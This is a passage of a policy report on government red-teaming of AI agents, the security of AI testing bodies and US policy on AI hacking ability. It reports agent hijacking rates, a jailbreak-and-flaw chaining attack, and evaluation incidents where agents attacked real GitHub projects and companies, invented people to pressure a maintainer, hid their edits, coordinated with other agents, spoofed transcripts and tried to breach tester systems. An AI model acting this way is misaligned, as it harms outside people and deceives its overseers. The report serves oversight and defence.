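In tests published in January 2025, CAISI used AgentDojo, a public testing framework from ETH Zurich that simulates office, travel, messaging and banking software. In each scenario, an AI agent came across a planted instruction while doing an ordinary task. CAISI counted the agent as hijacked if it carried out the instruction. The agents ran on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been among the models most resistant to hijacking.

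The strongest attack that came with the framework worked 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and AISI then designed new attacks for this model using some of the office tasks, and tested them on others they had set aside. The best new attack worked 81% of the time, so a ministry that had seen only the first result would have badly underestimated the risk. The new attacks also succeeded in the other three settings, which suggests that a real attacker might not need to know much about the victim's software.

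CAISI next looked at five planted tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom for them. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but CAISI warned against relying on the average. Getting the agent to run a malicious program often worked and could enable many other attacks. Stealing large amounts of data worked much less often but would do far more damage than sending a harmless email.

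When CAISI made 25 attempts at each attack, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. Even an attack that works only 10% of the time should succeed at least once in 25 independent attempts about 93% of the time. Since the average reached only 80%, the attack probably had almost no chance in a fair number of cases, however often CAISI repeated it. A defender would want to know what those cases had in common.

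CAISI did not report any change that Anthropic made in response, but it released its improvements to AgentDojo for others to use. It later helped analyse a much larger competition, hosted by the security company Gray Swan, in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, attackers hijacked agents on every model at least once, but succeeded far more often with some models than others. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models tended to work on weaker ones too, but not vice versa.

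### What the companies repaired

In July 2025 CAISI red-teamed ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer and use websites on a person's behalf. CAISI found two conventional software flaws and at first thought they were useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. It then combined them with a hijacking attack, which succeeded about half the time. Under certain conditions, a sophisticated attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user was logged in. CAISI reported the problem immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

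Security specialists call this chaining, and they look for it because weaknesses that seem minor can combine into a serious one. Here the chain involved both the software and the model. Conventional testers might have dismissed the two flaws, and machine-learning researchers might never have found them.

Between May and August 2025, AISI worked with OpenAI to test safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked it again, with meetings roughly every week. AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI changed the product, corrected how it enforced its policies, trained some of its filters further, and closed gaps through which harmful material could pass without triggering them.

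AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, it needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack, and it set off many alarms while developing one. With normal monitoring, OpenAI would probably have noticed an attacker doing this and eventually banned the account.

CAISI and AISI tested several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters designed to catch jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found weaknesses before and after release, and many involved disguising harmful content so that the filters did not recognise it. Anthropic patched some of these weaknesses and improved its detection of others. One universal jailbreak exposed a class of weaknesses that led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards.

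These accounts come from the companies, which have an interest in showing that their products improved. CAISI (2025) and UK AISI endorsed both accounts. But neither company gave success rates from before and after it repaired its misuse safeguards, so outsiders can tell that the testing led to changes but not how much safer the products became.

### Bugs and jailbreaks

Most of these practices come from conventional security. A researcher who finds a software flaw normally tells the vendor privately and gives it time to fix the flaw before publishing. A severity rating, based on how easy an attack is and how much harm it could do, helps the vendor decide what to fix first. After the fix, someone repeats the attack to check that it no longer works.

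AISI and the NCSC have tried to adapt these habits to AI, starting from the NCSC's existing guidance on software flaws. UK AISI's *From bugs to bypasses* introduced this work. Professional Security reported that they suggested principles for programmes that invite outsiders to report ways around safeguards, sometimes for a bounty. They thought new bounty programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic could be useful, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

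Many AI companies lack even basic procedures for receiving reports of weaknesses. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 vendors in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* and found that 36% offered no channel for reporting a weakness and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argued in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that researchers still had no safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks to companies, and proposed borrowing the disclosure system that cybersecurity built decades ago.

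That system only partly fits jailbreaks. A programmer can often find the faulty line of code, correct it and confirm that the attack now fails. A jailbreak exploits behaviour that the model learned in training, so there is no single line to correct. If the developer blocks one version of the attack, a slightly different version may still work. Much stricter filters will also block legitimate questions from biologists and network defenders. Testers therefore have to invent new attacks after a repair, because they learn very little from repeating only the old one.

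Severity is also harder to rate. The same attack may work on one attempt and fail on the next, and the harm it can do depends on the model behind the safeguards. A jailbreak that was a nuisance on last year's model could be dangerous on this year's model.

Private disclosure is more complicated when an attack works on several companies' models. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, called universal jailbreaks "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs". A researcher who tells only one company leaves the others exposed, but telling more companies increases the risk of a leak.

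When nobody can fully fix a weakness, the developer can still limit the damage. CAISI's request for information on agent security in the Federal Register (2026) mentions the old principle of least privilege, which means giving an agent access only to what it needs. For example, an attacker who hijacks an agent without email access can't use it to email anyone's files.

### Does a failed attack prove anything?

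Sceptics can argue that a failed attack proves only that these testers failed, with these methods and in the time they had. CAISI's results are good evidence for this view, because its attack success rate rose from 11% to 81% against the same model when only the attacks improved.

If an attack fails 300 times in a row, testers can be about 95% confident that its true success rate is below 1%, assuming the attempts are independent. But this result applies only to that attack, and a real attacker will look for a better one. In November 2026 AISI published a case study on a related weakness in tests of monitors, the systems that watch AI models for bad behaviour. It found that the way evaluators select attacks can make their claims about a monitor's reliability misleading.

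If a strong team with weeks to work, inside access and the freedom to design new attacks fails to break the safeguards, that is decent evidence that less skilled attackers will also fail for now. Failure is weak evidence if the testers only ran a list of published attacks against the public product. AISI also argues that safeguards can be worthwhile even if someone eventually breaks them, because strong protection on the most capable models delays when dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available, giving others time to prepare.

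The useful result is usually an estimate of how much effort an attack takes, which AISI has been able to make because its attacks have always succeeded eventually. A safeguard that takes a specialist a working day to break will stop many criminals, but a foreign intelligence service can easily spare the day. Testers who report a failure should state who attacked, for how long, with what access and whether they could adapt their methods. Without those details, an official can't tell which attackers the result applies to.

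### Were the Chinese models tested fairly?

CAISI also evaluates Chinese models, as President Trump's AI Action Plan directs. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than agents based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI did not mention any fix by DeepSeek.

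CAISI's next two reports on Chinese models did not cover safeguards. One compared the ability of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking with that of GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss and earlier DeepSeek models, and also measured censorship and adoption. Kimi's answers agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when it was asked in Chinese and 7% in English. The other compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Opus 4.6 on ability and cost only.

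CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found mixed results for the model's safeguards. CAISI used the most effective of 31 public hijacking attacks for each model and situation, and none hijacked GLM-5.2. When an automated system tailored attacks to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. It also refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused in 10 longer tasks that involved turning a known software flaw into a working attack without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did.

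In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, mainly for hacking ability, and described the test in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. TechInformed reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. The comparison can't establish whether Kimi K3 or the closed American models had better safeguards, because the American models' external filters were switched off so that the testers could measure their abilities.

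Critics have good political and technical reasons to question these comparisons. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous, which test scores alone can't establish. The tests also treated the models differently. In the GLM-5.2 safeguard tests, CAISI reached the American models through online services with their filters on, but ran the Chinese models on its own servers without added filters. It also ran DeepSeek's weights itself in 2025, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The Chinese companies' own services may have filters that CAISI never tested, and CAISI acknowledged in the GLM-5.2 report that results on those services could differ.

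CAISI says it tested each model in the form people would use. The American models had the same protections as the public versions, and CAISI set up the Chinese models as someone who downloads and runs them would. Running the weights directly also keeps a hosting company's filters from affecting the results. Anzen Research, a little-known group that audited Kimi K3, warned that some of its refusal figures partly reflected such filters.

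There is also some evidence against a general bias. CAISI said it chose its tests for DeepSeek V4 Pro before seeing the results, and reported that the model was cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. Its findings on GLM-5.2 and hijacking were also fairly favourable.

I think the comparison is fair for a company deciding whether to rent a protected American model or run a Chinese one on its own servers. It's a poor basis for saying DeepSeek trains its models 12 times less carefully, or for judging the safety of DeepSeek's own app. To answer those questions, CAISI would have to compare Chinese open-weight models with American ones, such as gpt-oss, and test the Chinese companies' services with their filters on. A proposal published in Just Security would make such comparisons routine and hold every model, open or closed, American or foreign, to the same measurable standards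 for jailbreaks and hijacking.

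## How is the testing itself kept secure?

A government that tests unreleased AI models becomes a target because its testers hold unprotected models and lists of working jailbreaks. They also run agents whose task is to break into computers. A testing body's threat model therefore has to cover outside attackers, insiders, and the AI system under test.

### Who might attack a testing body?

METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons, does similar work to government testers and has described two attacks on its own systems. METR (2026) sorts the information it holds into four classes by sensitivity. The least sensitive class covers published results. The second covers unpublished results and account keys for models that anyone can use, and the third covers results and keys for unreleased models or models without safeguards. The most sensitive class covers developers' secrets, such as how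 they train a model and when they plan to release it.

In March 2026 thieves stole one of METR's keys from a researcher's personal server and used it for three weeks, consuming about $600,000 worth of free credits from the developer. In May a group used AI agents to probe METR's public systems and tried to phish its staff, apparently for money and perhaps for access to frontier models. METR believes that neither group reached sensitive information. But during the May campaign one of its public tools had a flaw that could have exposed unpublished results, including some sensitive ones that METR had stored there by mistake. An independent researcher found the flaw and told METR.

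A foreign intelligence service would have more time and skill than these thieves. It would probably also rather secretly copy an unreleased model than get free credits, so it wouldn't give itself away by running up a huge bill.

Insiders, including contractors, already have some of the access that an outsider would have to steal. In April 2026, unauthorised users reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos model through a contractor, according to the AI-generated summary in OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026). Insiders can compromise security by mistake, as did the METR researcher whose server leaked the key.

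The system under test can also learn things that its testers want to hide. In April AISI described putting OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running untrusted software. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July, describes a more hostile case, in which AISI had accidentally given a model a hacking task that was impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing infrastructure, which set off a security alert. AISI lost no data, but it said the attempt could have succeeded against a less secure design. Testers let a model into their systems, which a spy would have to break into, and they also give it hacking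 tools and often remove its restraints.

### What each protection is for

Most of the protections are ordinary security measures. Separate networks keep an intruder in one system from reaching the next. After the May attack, METR moved its public applications to a separate environment so that a mistake there can't expose internal data. Testers need the same separation around a sandbox, so that an agent that escapes can't reach anything valuable.

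Limits on outbound connections stop an agent from reaching other people's systems. They also make it harder for a spy to send stolen material out, especially model weights, which are very large files.

Least privilege limits the damage when another protection fails. The METR researcher had no access to sensitive models, so the key the thieves got was expensive but didn't let them reach those models. Vetting makes staff and contractors less likely to abuse their access. It can't prevent honest mistakes, so even thoroughly vetted people should have narrow permissions.

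Logs let investigators reconstruct what happened, but someone first has to notice a problem. METR was slow to notice the theft because its normal work involves heavy usage and frequent errors, and because it was not paying for the credits. Testers also need logs that don't depend on the model's own account. AISI found that models did not reliably admit to attempted cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time.

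Live monitoring is meant to stop harm before it happens. Some runs last more than a day, so people can't watch every step, and software has to alert someone who can intervene. That person needs a stop procedure, agreed in advance, that covers who may end the test, how to cut the connections and whom to call.

A written scope lists the systems that the agent may attack. It helps testers recognise a violation, but it does not physically prevent one.

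The precautions testers need depend on their level of access. Someone who only sends questions to a public model needs far fewer than someone with a copy of the weights. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, consulted 39 experts and drew up a matrix of the risks of different types of access. Precautions also need staff to run them. In response to its two incidents, METR hired a security lead and planned to hire a full-time security engineer.

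### AISI's agents on the live internet

On 25 July 2026, four days after AISI published the case of the impossible task, agents in another AISI test began to act outside it. AISI was comparing two cyber ranges in 122 runs with seven models. It had given the agents open internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block help with hacking.

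According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 in 1 of its 35 runs.

In the worst sequence, a Mythos 5 agent attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that others will later install. It submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on the code-sharing site GitHub, then invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent malicious files to real people. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

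The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no real-world harm, although some actions had limited effects outside the test. It acknowledged that in several cases the outcome had depended on people being alert, with no reliable technical barrier as a backup.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. The alert came from the institute's general monitoring because AISI had not set up live monitoring of the evaluation. By the time of the alert, the activity had been going on for up to three days. AISI informed OpenAI on 3 August, according to OpenAI (2026), and published its own account the next day.

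The agents used a connection that AISI had opened on purpose. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* pointed out that they did not break out of the sandbox. AISI had accepted this risk with older models and admitted that it had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. The delay is harder to excuse because, in a case AISI published on 21 July, a model had also turned to the open internet when it could not solve its task.

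Poor instructions contributed to this behaviour. The prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but it did not explain how the agents could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. But AISI saw the same behaviour in some runs where the agent had all the instructions it needed.

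Later experiments suggest that clearer instructions would not have been enough. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The AISI team repeatedly edited the model's summary of its work to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. This did not reduce the rate of attacks, according to The Indian Express's *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026).

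Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of them, compared with 0–13% for three other models (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). A closed connection would have stopped the attack however often a model began it. AISI (2026) concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

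AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the incident. With support from the NCSC, it tightened controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs evaluations. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its evaluation work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

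### Tests that were supposed to be offline

Irregular, which had studied token limits with AISI, also ran hacking exercises on OpenAI's models. It told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. The name of one fictional target happened to match a real website's address, and an OpenAI model broke into the real site and used login details it found there. Irregular informed OpenAI on 29 July and paused the evaluations. It found no impact beyond the site's own data, but its audit was still under way when OpenAI published this account in August.

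Anthropic disclosed three similar incidents on 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations. In one of them, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In August, it found a fourth incident, from January, that the first search had missed. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Anthropic notified everyone affected and halted its external cyber evaluations, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

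Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that one partner built all four evaluations. That partner was probably Irregular, which told OpenAI that the same testing environment had produced related incidents with other companies' models. OpenAI's statement does not name those companies. The Indian Express lists Meta and Google among the developers that have disclosed undesired behaviour by their agents, and Kumari mentions Meta's Muse Spark as a case that exposed weaknesses in testing environments, but OpenAI's statement does not show whether Irregular was involved with either company.

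Telling a model that it is offline when it isn't makes a test more dangerous, because the model then has good reason to treat any website it finds as part of the exercise. A tester could check that the sandbox is offline before a run by trying to reach an outside address from inside it. Sharing a contractor also spreads the risk, since one faulty environment can affect several developers. OpenAI kept working with Irregular, which said it had added safeguards and was testing GPT-6 Astra by September.

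### The break-in at Hugging Face

The largest known incident began in a cyber evaluation at OpenAI. From 11 to 13 July, agents in the evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and broke in. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

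METR then investigated at OpenAI for six days, without payment. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned board, and 700 had joined the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. They were apparently trying to understand how the evaluation's scoring software worked. METR also judged 7% of the transcripts it examined to be spoofed, which is a strong reason to keep separate network logs that agents can't alter.

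Testers have to isolate agents from each other as well as from the internet. If 1,200 agents can share what they learn, a weakness that one finds soon becomes available to all the others, and a plan for containing a single agent won't cover this.

Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. The company also promised to review its approach to outside testing, including how it agrees on scope, handles requests for internet access and decides when to stop a test.

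### GPT-6 Astra in a simulation

AISI used only simulated targets in its next published test of this behaviour. On 28 September, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. With its cyber classifiers off, Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

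OpenAI reported that in its own tests of realistic browsing and office settings, Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions. Both findings may be correct, because a model can become more careful with someone's files and still be more willing to break the rules during a hacking task. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, criticised OpenAI for leaving independent findings out of its launch announcement. Those findings, which cover cases in which Astra asked for permission and went ahead without getting it, do appear in the system card, the safety document OpenAI published with the model.

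Astra may have attacked because it recognised the simulation and concluded that nobody could get hurt. This explanation is less reassuring because Mythos 5 reasoned in the same way about real people in July. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

### How much realism is worth the risk?

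If AISI had sealed off its July test completely, the agents could not have contacted anyone. But real attackers can look up manuals, download tools and rent servers. A model that fails without these may succeed with them, and officials who saw only the sealed test could wrongly conclude that the model was harmless.

Testers can recover much of the realism without giving agents access to the whole internet. They can put copies of common tools and manuals inside the sandbox, or allow connections only to approved sites. They would have to choose those sites carefully. GitHub, for example, is one of the most useful places to find hacking tools, but the Mythos 5 agent also attacked there. Testers could let agents download from GitHub but block them from posting anything.

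Real people are harder to replace with simulations. A simulated maintainer lets testers see whether a model will attempt deception, but not whether an actual maintainer would fall for it. Researchers could study that separately with volunteers, which seems much better than letting an agent find its own subjects.

Some tests may still need a live connection. A sensible rule would be to run the model in a closed simulation first and connect it only if it stays within scope. Neither Mythos 5 nor GPT-6 Astra would currently pass this check with its classifiers off.

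### Did the government's testers do better?

AISI noticed its problem sooner than the two companies noticed theirs.

| Incident | Activity began | Tester found out | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's July runs | 25 July | 28 July | AISI's own security monitoring |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | Hugging Face had disclosed the attack four days earlier |
| Anthropic's four incidents | January, for the earliest | July and August | Searches of old transcripts |

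This favours AISI's monitoring and stop procedure, but AISI was no better at preventing misuse. It deliberately gave its agents the internet access they misused, whereas the agents in Irregular's tests had internet access by mistake.

The testers' incident counts are not comparable. Agents went out of scope in about 8% of AISI's 122 runs, while Anthropic's first search found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000. AISI counted every unsanctioned action, including failed ones, but Anthropic counted only cases in which a model got into someone else's system. All of AISI's runs also had a particularly hard task and an open connection.

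Outside experts have been somewhat kinder to AISI than to the companies. In *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier acknowledged being harder on the companies than on independent evaluators, and said OpenAI had "screwed up really badly". But he wanted better security from everyone who does this work, because the models are "relentlessly proactive". Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, introduced AISI's incident with "It happened again".

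The public record is too limited to show whether governments are generally better at this. AISI is the only government tester in the comparison, and most of the accounts come from the organisations that made the mistakes. A tester with poor monitoring might also report no incidents because it failed to notice them. METR's investigation at OpenAI was more independent, and AISI said in August that it intended to have METR review its case too. For a fairer comparison, someone would have to run the same harmless drill at each organisation, using an agent that deliberately goes out of scope, and time how long staff take to stop it.

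## How do test results become government decisions?

The United States has no fixed process for turning test results into government decisions. No federal agency approves AI models for release, so in 2026 officials mostly negotiated with the companies that built them. But between April and August, officials also ordered a secret threshold for hacking ability, changed how federal agencies choose which software flaws to repair, and opened a clearinghouse for such flaws. They forced one company to switch off its two newest models for more than two weeks.

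### The reaction to Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it to about 50 organisations instead of the public. According to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, the aim was to let selected partners strengthen their defences before others could get the technology.

Officials had two main pieces of public evidence. Anthropic, which knew the model best but was selling it, reported that the model could exploit flaws in major operating systems by itself. AISI, which was independent, found that the model could complete a simulated attack on a company, but nobody was defending the simulated network. The US Treasury could not tell from these results how many American banks the model could break into.

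Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent convened the heads of the largest banks on the day of the announcement and called the model's abilities a "step function change", according to Horizon. He and Vice President JD Vance had already questioned the heads of leading technology companies about the security of their models. Warning the banks carried little risk and didn't require a precise estimate of the threat, because patching their systems would improve them even if the threat was exaggerated.

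Decisions about the model itself needed more expertise, and it is unclear how much the officials in charge had. The Treasury had done little on AI before Mythos, and Horizon found limited public information about which of its offices would do the technical work. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which reportedly led much of the drafting of the executive order, has a few dozen staff and had lost some of its AI specialists by June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes ten weeks in which the company worked closely with the Treasury, the cyber director's office, CAISI and national security agencies while the government developed its approach. Officials could therefore consult people who understood the model, but those people worked for a company that the policy would affect.

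The White House considered stricter measures that spring. It opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos Preview to about 70 more organisations, partly because it doubted that the company had enough computing power to serve both them and the government. By early May, officials were also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to test AI models that federal, state and local governments use, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). Roll Call (2026) reported that they had also considered mandatory reviews but dropped the idea.

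Trump had planned to sign an order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. His objection was to the burden of regulation, and hacking scores couldn't measure how much a review would slow American companies down, even if higher scores showed that a model was more dangerous.

### What the executive order provides

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability and a voluntary framework for companies to share their models.

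The benchmark covers only "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the scheme. The White House order also does not mention safeguards. Two products built on the same model might therefore get the same classification, even if one refuses hacking requests and the other carries them out.

The NSA director sets the threshold after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, is consulted on the design of the process but is not listed for this decision. The NSA director presumably also judges whether a particular model meets the threshold, though the wording leaves some doubt. Breaking Defense (2026) noted that the order gives no detail on how the NSA will define a covered model.

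### One model's route through the scheme

A company finishing a hypothetical model called Heron can ask the government whether the model is covered, or skip the scheme. If it asks, testers run the classified benchmark. Someone then has to check that the test set-up allows Heron to perform as well as it can. Heron's engineers would be good at spotting a faulty set-up, but they see the assessment only if the agencies share it. The order also has no appeals procedure, according to Biometric Update's *Trump's frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered*.

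If the NSA director finds that Heron is covered, the company can give federal agencies up to 30 days' access before it releases the model to other trusted partners. Public release may come much later, although Breaking Defense described the period as the 30 days before publication. A power company might get Heron in October and the public in December, or both might get it in the same week. The order sets no minimum gap between the two releases, so it doesn't guarantee defenders any head start.

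The company and the government choose the trusted partners together. The company might propose large software firms that are also its best customers, while CISA might prefer a rural water utility. Before choosing the utility, they need to know whether it has anyone who can act on Heron's findings and whether it can stop a thief from taking over its account. The order does not define trust or specify who decides if the company and the government disagree. Biometric Update warned that early access could create a privileged group and increase established firms' advantage.

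Suppose that on day 20 the testers see Heron break into a well-defended network. They can warn the company and ask it to wait. They can't use the order to stop the release, because under one clause section 3 can't be read to authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. But that clause limits only section 3, and another preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used such a power against Anthropic.

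### What is in the August framework?

The agencies had until 1 August to finish the voluntary framework. On 3 August a White House official announced that they had met the deadline. The White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

Officials briefed companies the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited three people familiar with the discussions who said the White House did not plan to publish the framework. The public therefore knows little beyond what the order requires. Officials and companies discussed open-source models at the meetings, but nobody has explained what they decided. It was also unclear whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner, which matters to Britain because AISI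 tests many of the same models. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* predicted that the framework would resemble the evaluations already under way.

Some companies seem to have known more than others about the scheme. Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the briefing. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had reviewed a draft, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to join White House AI security meeting*. Both accounts could be right if the final version differed from the draft. A firm that missed the briefing might have to decide whether to join without being able to read the details.

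It is also unclear which companies joined. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among those taking part. But the White House announced no agreements after the meeting, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and a company can attend a briefing without handing over a model. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that later in August the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were participating. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and neither its text nor a list of participants appears to have become public since.

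Officials have good reasons to keep the test tasks secret. Developers who knew them could train their models to pass or fail, and attackers could learn which systems the best models can break. But officials could say how many models they had tested, and how many had passed the threshold, without revealing any tasks. Until they do, outsiders can't check whether the NSA treats similar models alike.

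In late September, Trump and six companies signed a separate voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It closely resembles pledges President Biden obtained in 2023. According to Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, it goes further in one respect, because the companies promised to embed outside experts who can raise the alarm. A company that signed the accord has not necessarily joined the NSA's scheme.

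The accord is easier for outsiders to follow because it has public deadlines. After a 3 December meeting, the White House announced that the companies had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

### Which flaws should an agency repair first?

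The order also dealt with defence, where officials could act without knowing exactly how good any model was. On 10 June CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which civilian federal agencies must follow. CISA linked the directive to how quickly AI can help people find and exploit software flaws.

Agencies usually know of more flaws than they can repair at once. Many organisations choose by a general severity score, which is the same wherever the software happens to run. Biometric Update reported that agencies must now rank flaws mainly by four other factors:

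- whether attackers can reach the vulnerable machine
- whether anyone is known to have exploited the flaw
- whether attackers can automate the attack
- how much control they would gain

An agency might have a flaw rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity on a machine that outsiders can't reach, and one rated 7.5 on its public website. If criminals are already exploiting the website's flaw with a program that gives them full control, the agency should repair that flaw first, despite its lower score.

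An agency's security staff can check most of this themselves, provided they have an accurate list of their machines. AI tests are most relevant to the question about automation. A flaw that once took a specialist days to exploit may become exploitable by a model in hundreds of networks overnight. If that becomes true of most flaws, agencies will no longer be able to use the automation question to choose between them and will have to rely on the other three.

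Of the 2026 measures, this directive probably fits its evidence best. CISA only had to believe that attacks were coming sooner after flaws were discovered. The new ranking would make sense even if AI stopped improving.

### Gold Eagle

CISA, the Department of War, software companies and operators of critical infrastructure contribute to Gold Eagle, the Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws. CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* describes a new platform, developed with Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, where outsiders can report flaws they have found with AI. Gold Eagle's participants also search for flaws themselves, using closed models that include Mythos, and coordinate so that several teams don't scan the same program while another goes unchecked.

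Once a report arrives, someone has to confirm that the flaw is real and decide how urgent it is. The software's maintainers then write a patch, and every organisation that uses the software has to install it. AI has most visibly sped up the discovery of flaws, but the later steps can take far longer. In 2021 CISA and many companies needed months to find and fix the copies of Log4j, a vulnerable logging tool hidden inside much commercial software. If Gold Eagle finds ten times as many flaws and maintainers can't write patches any faster, most of the new findings will wait in a queue.

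That queue would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service because it would list ways to break into systems through flaws that nobody had fixed yet. Biometric Update pointed out that the order provides no public governance structure or independent oversight for the clearinghouse. It also asked how participants would resolve a dispute with a company that wanted to delay disclosure.

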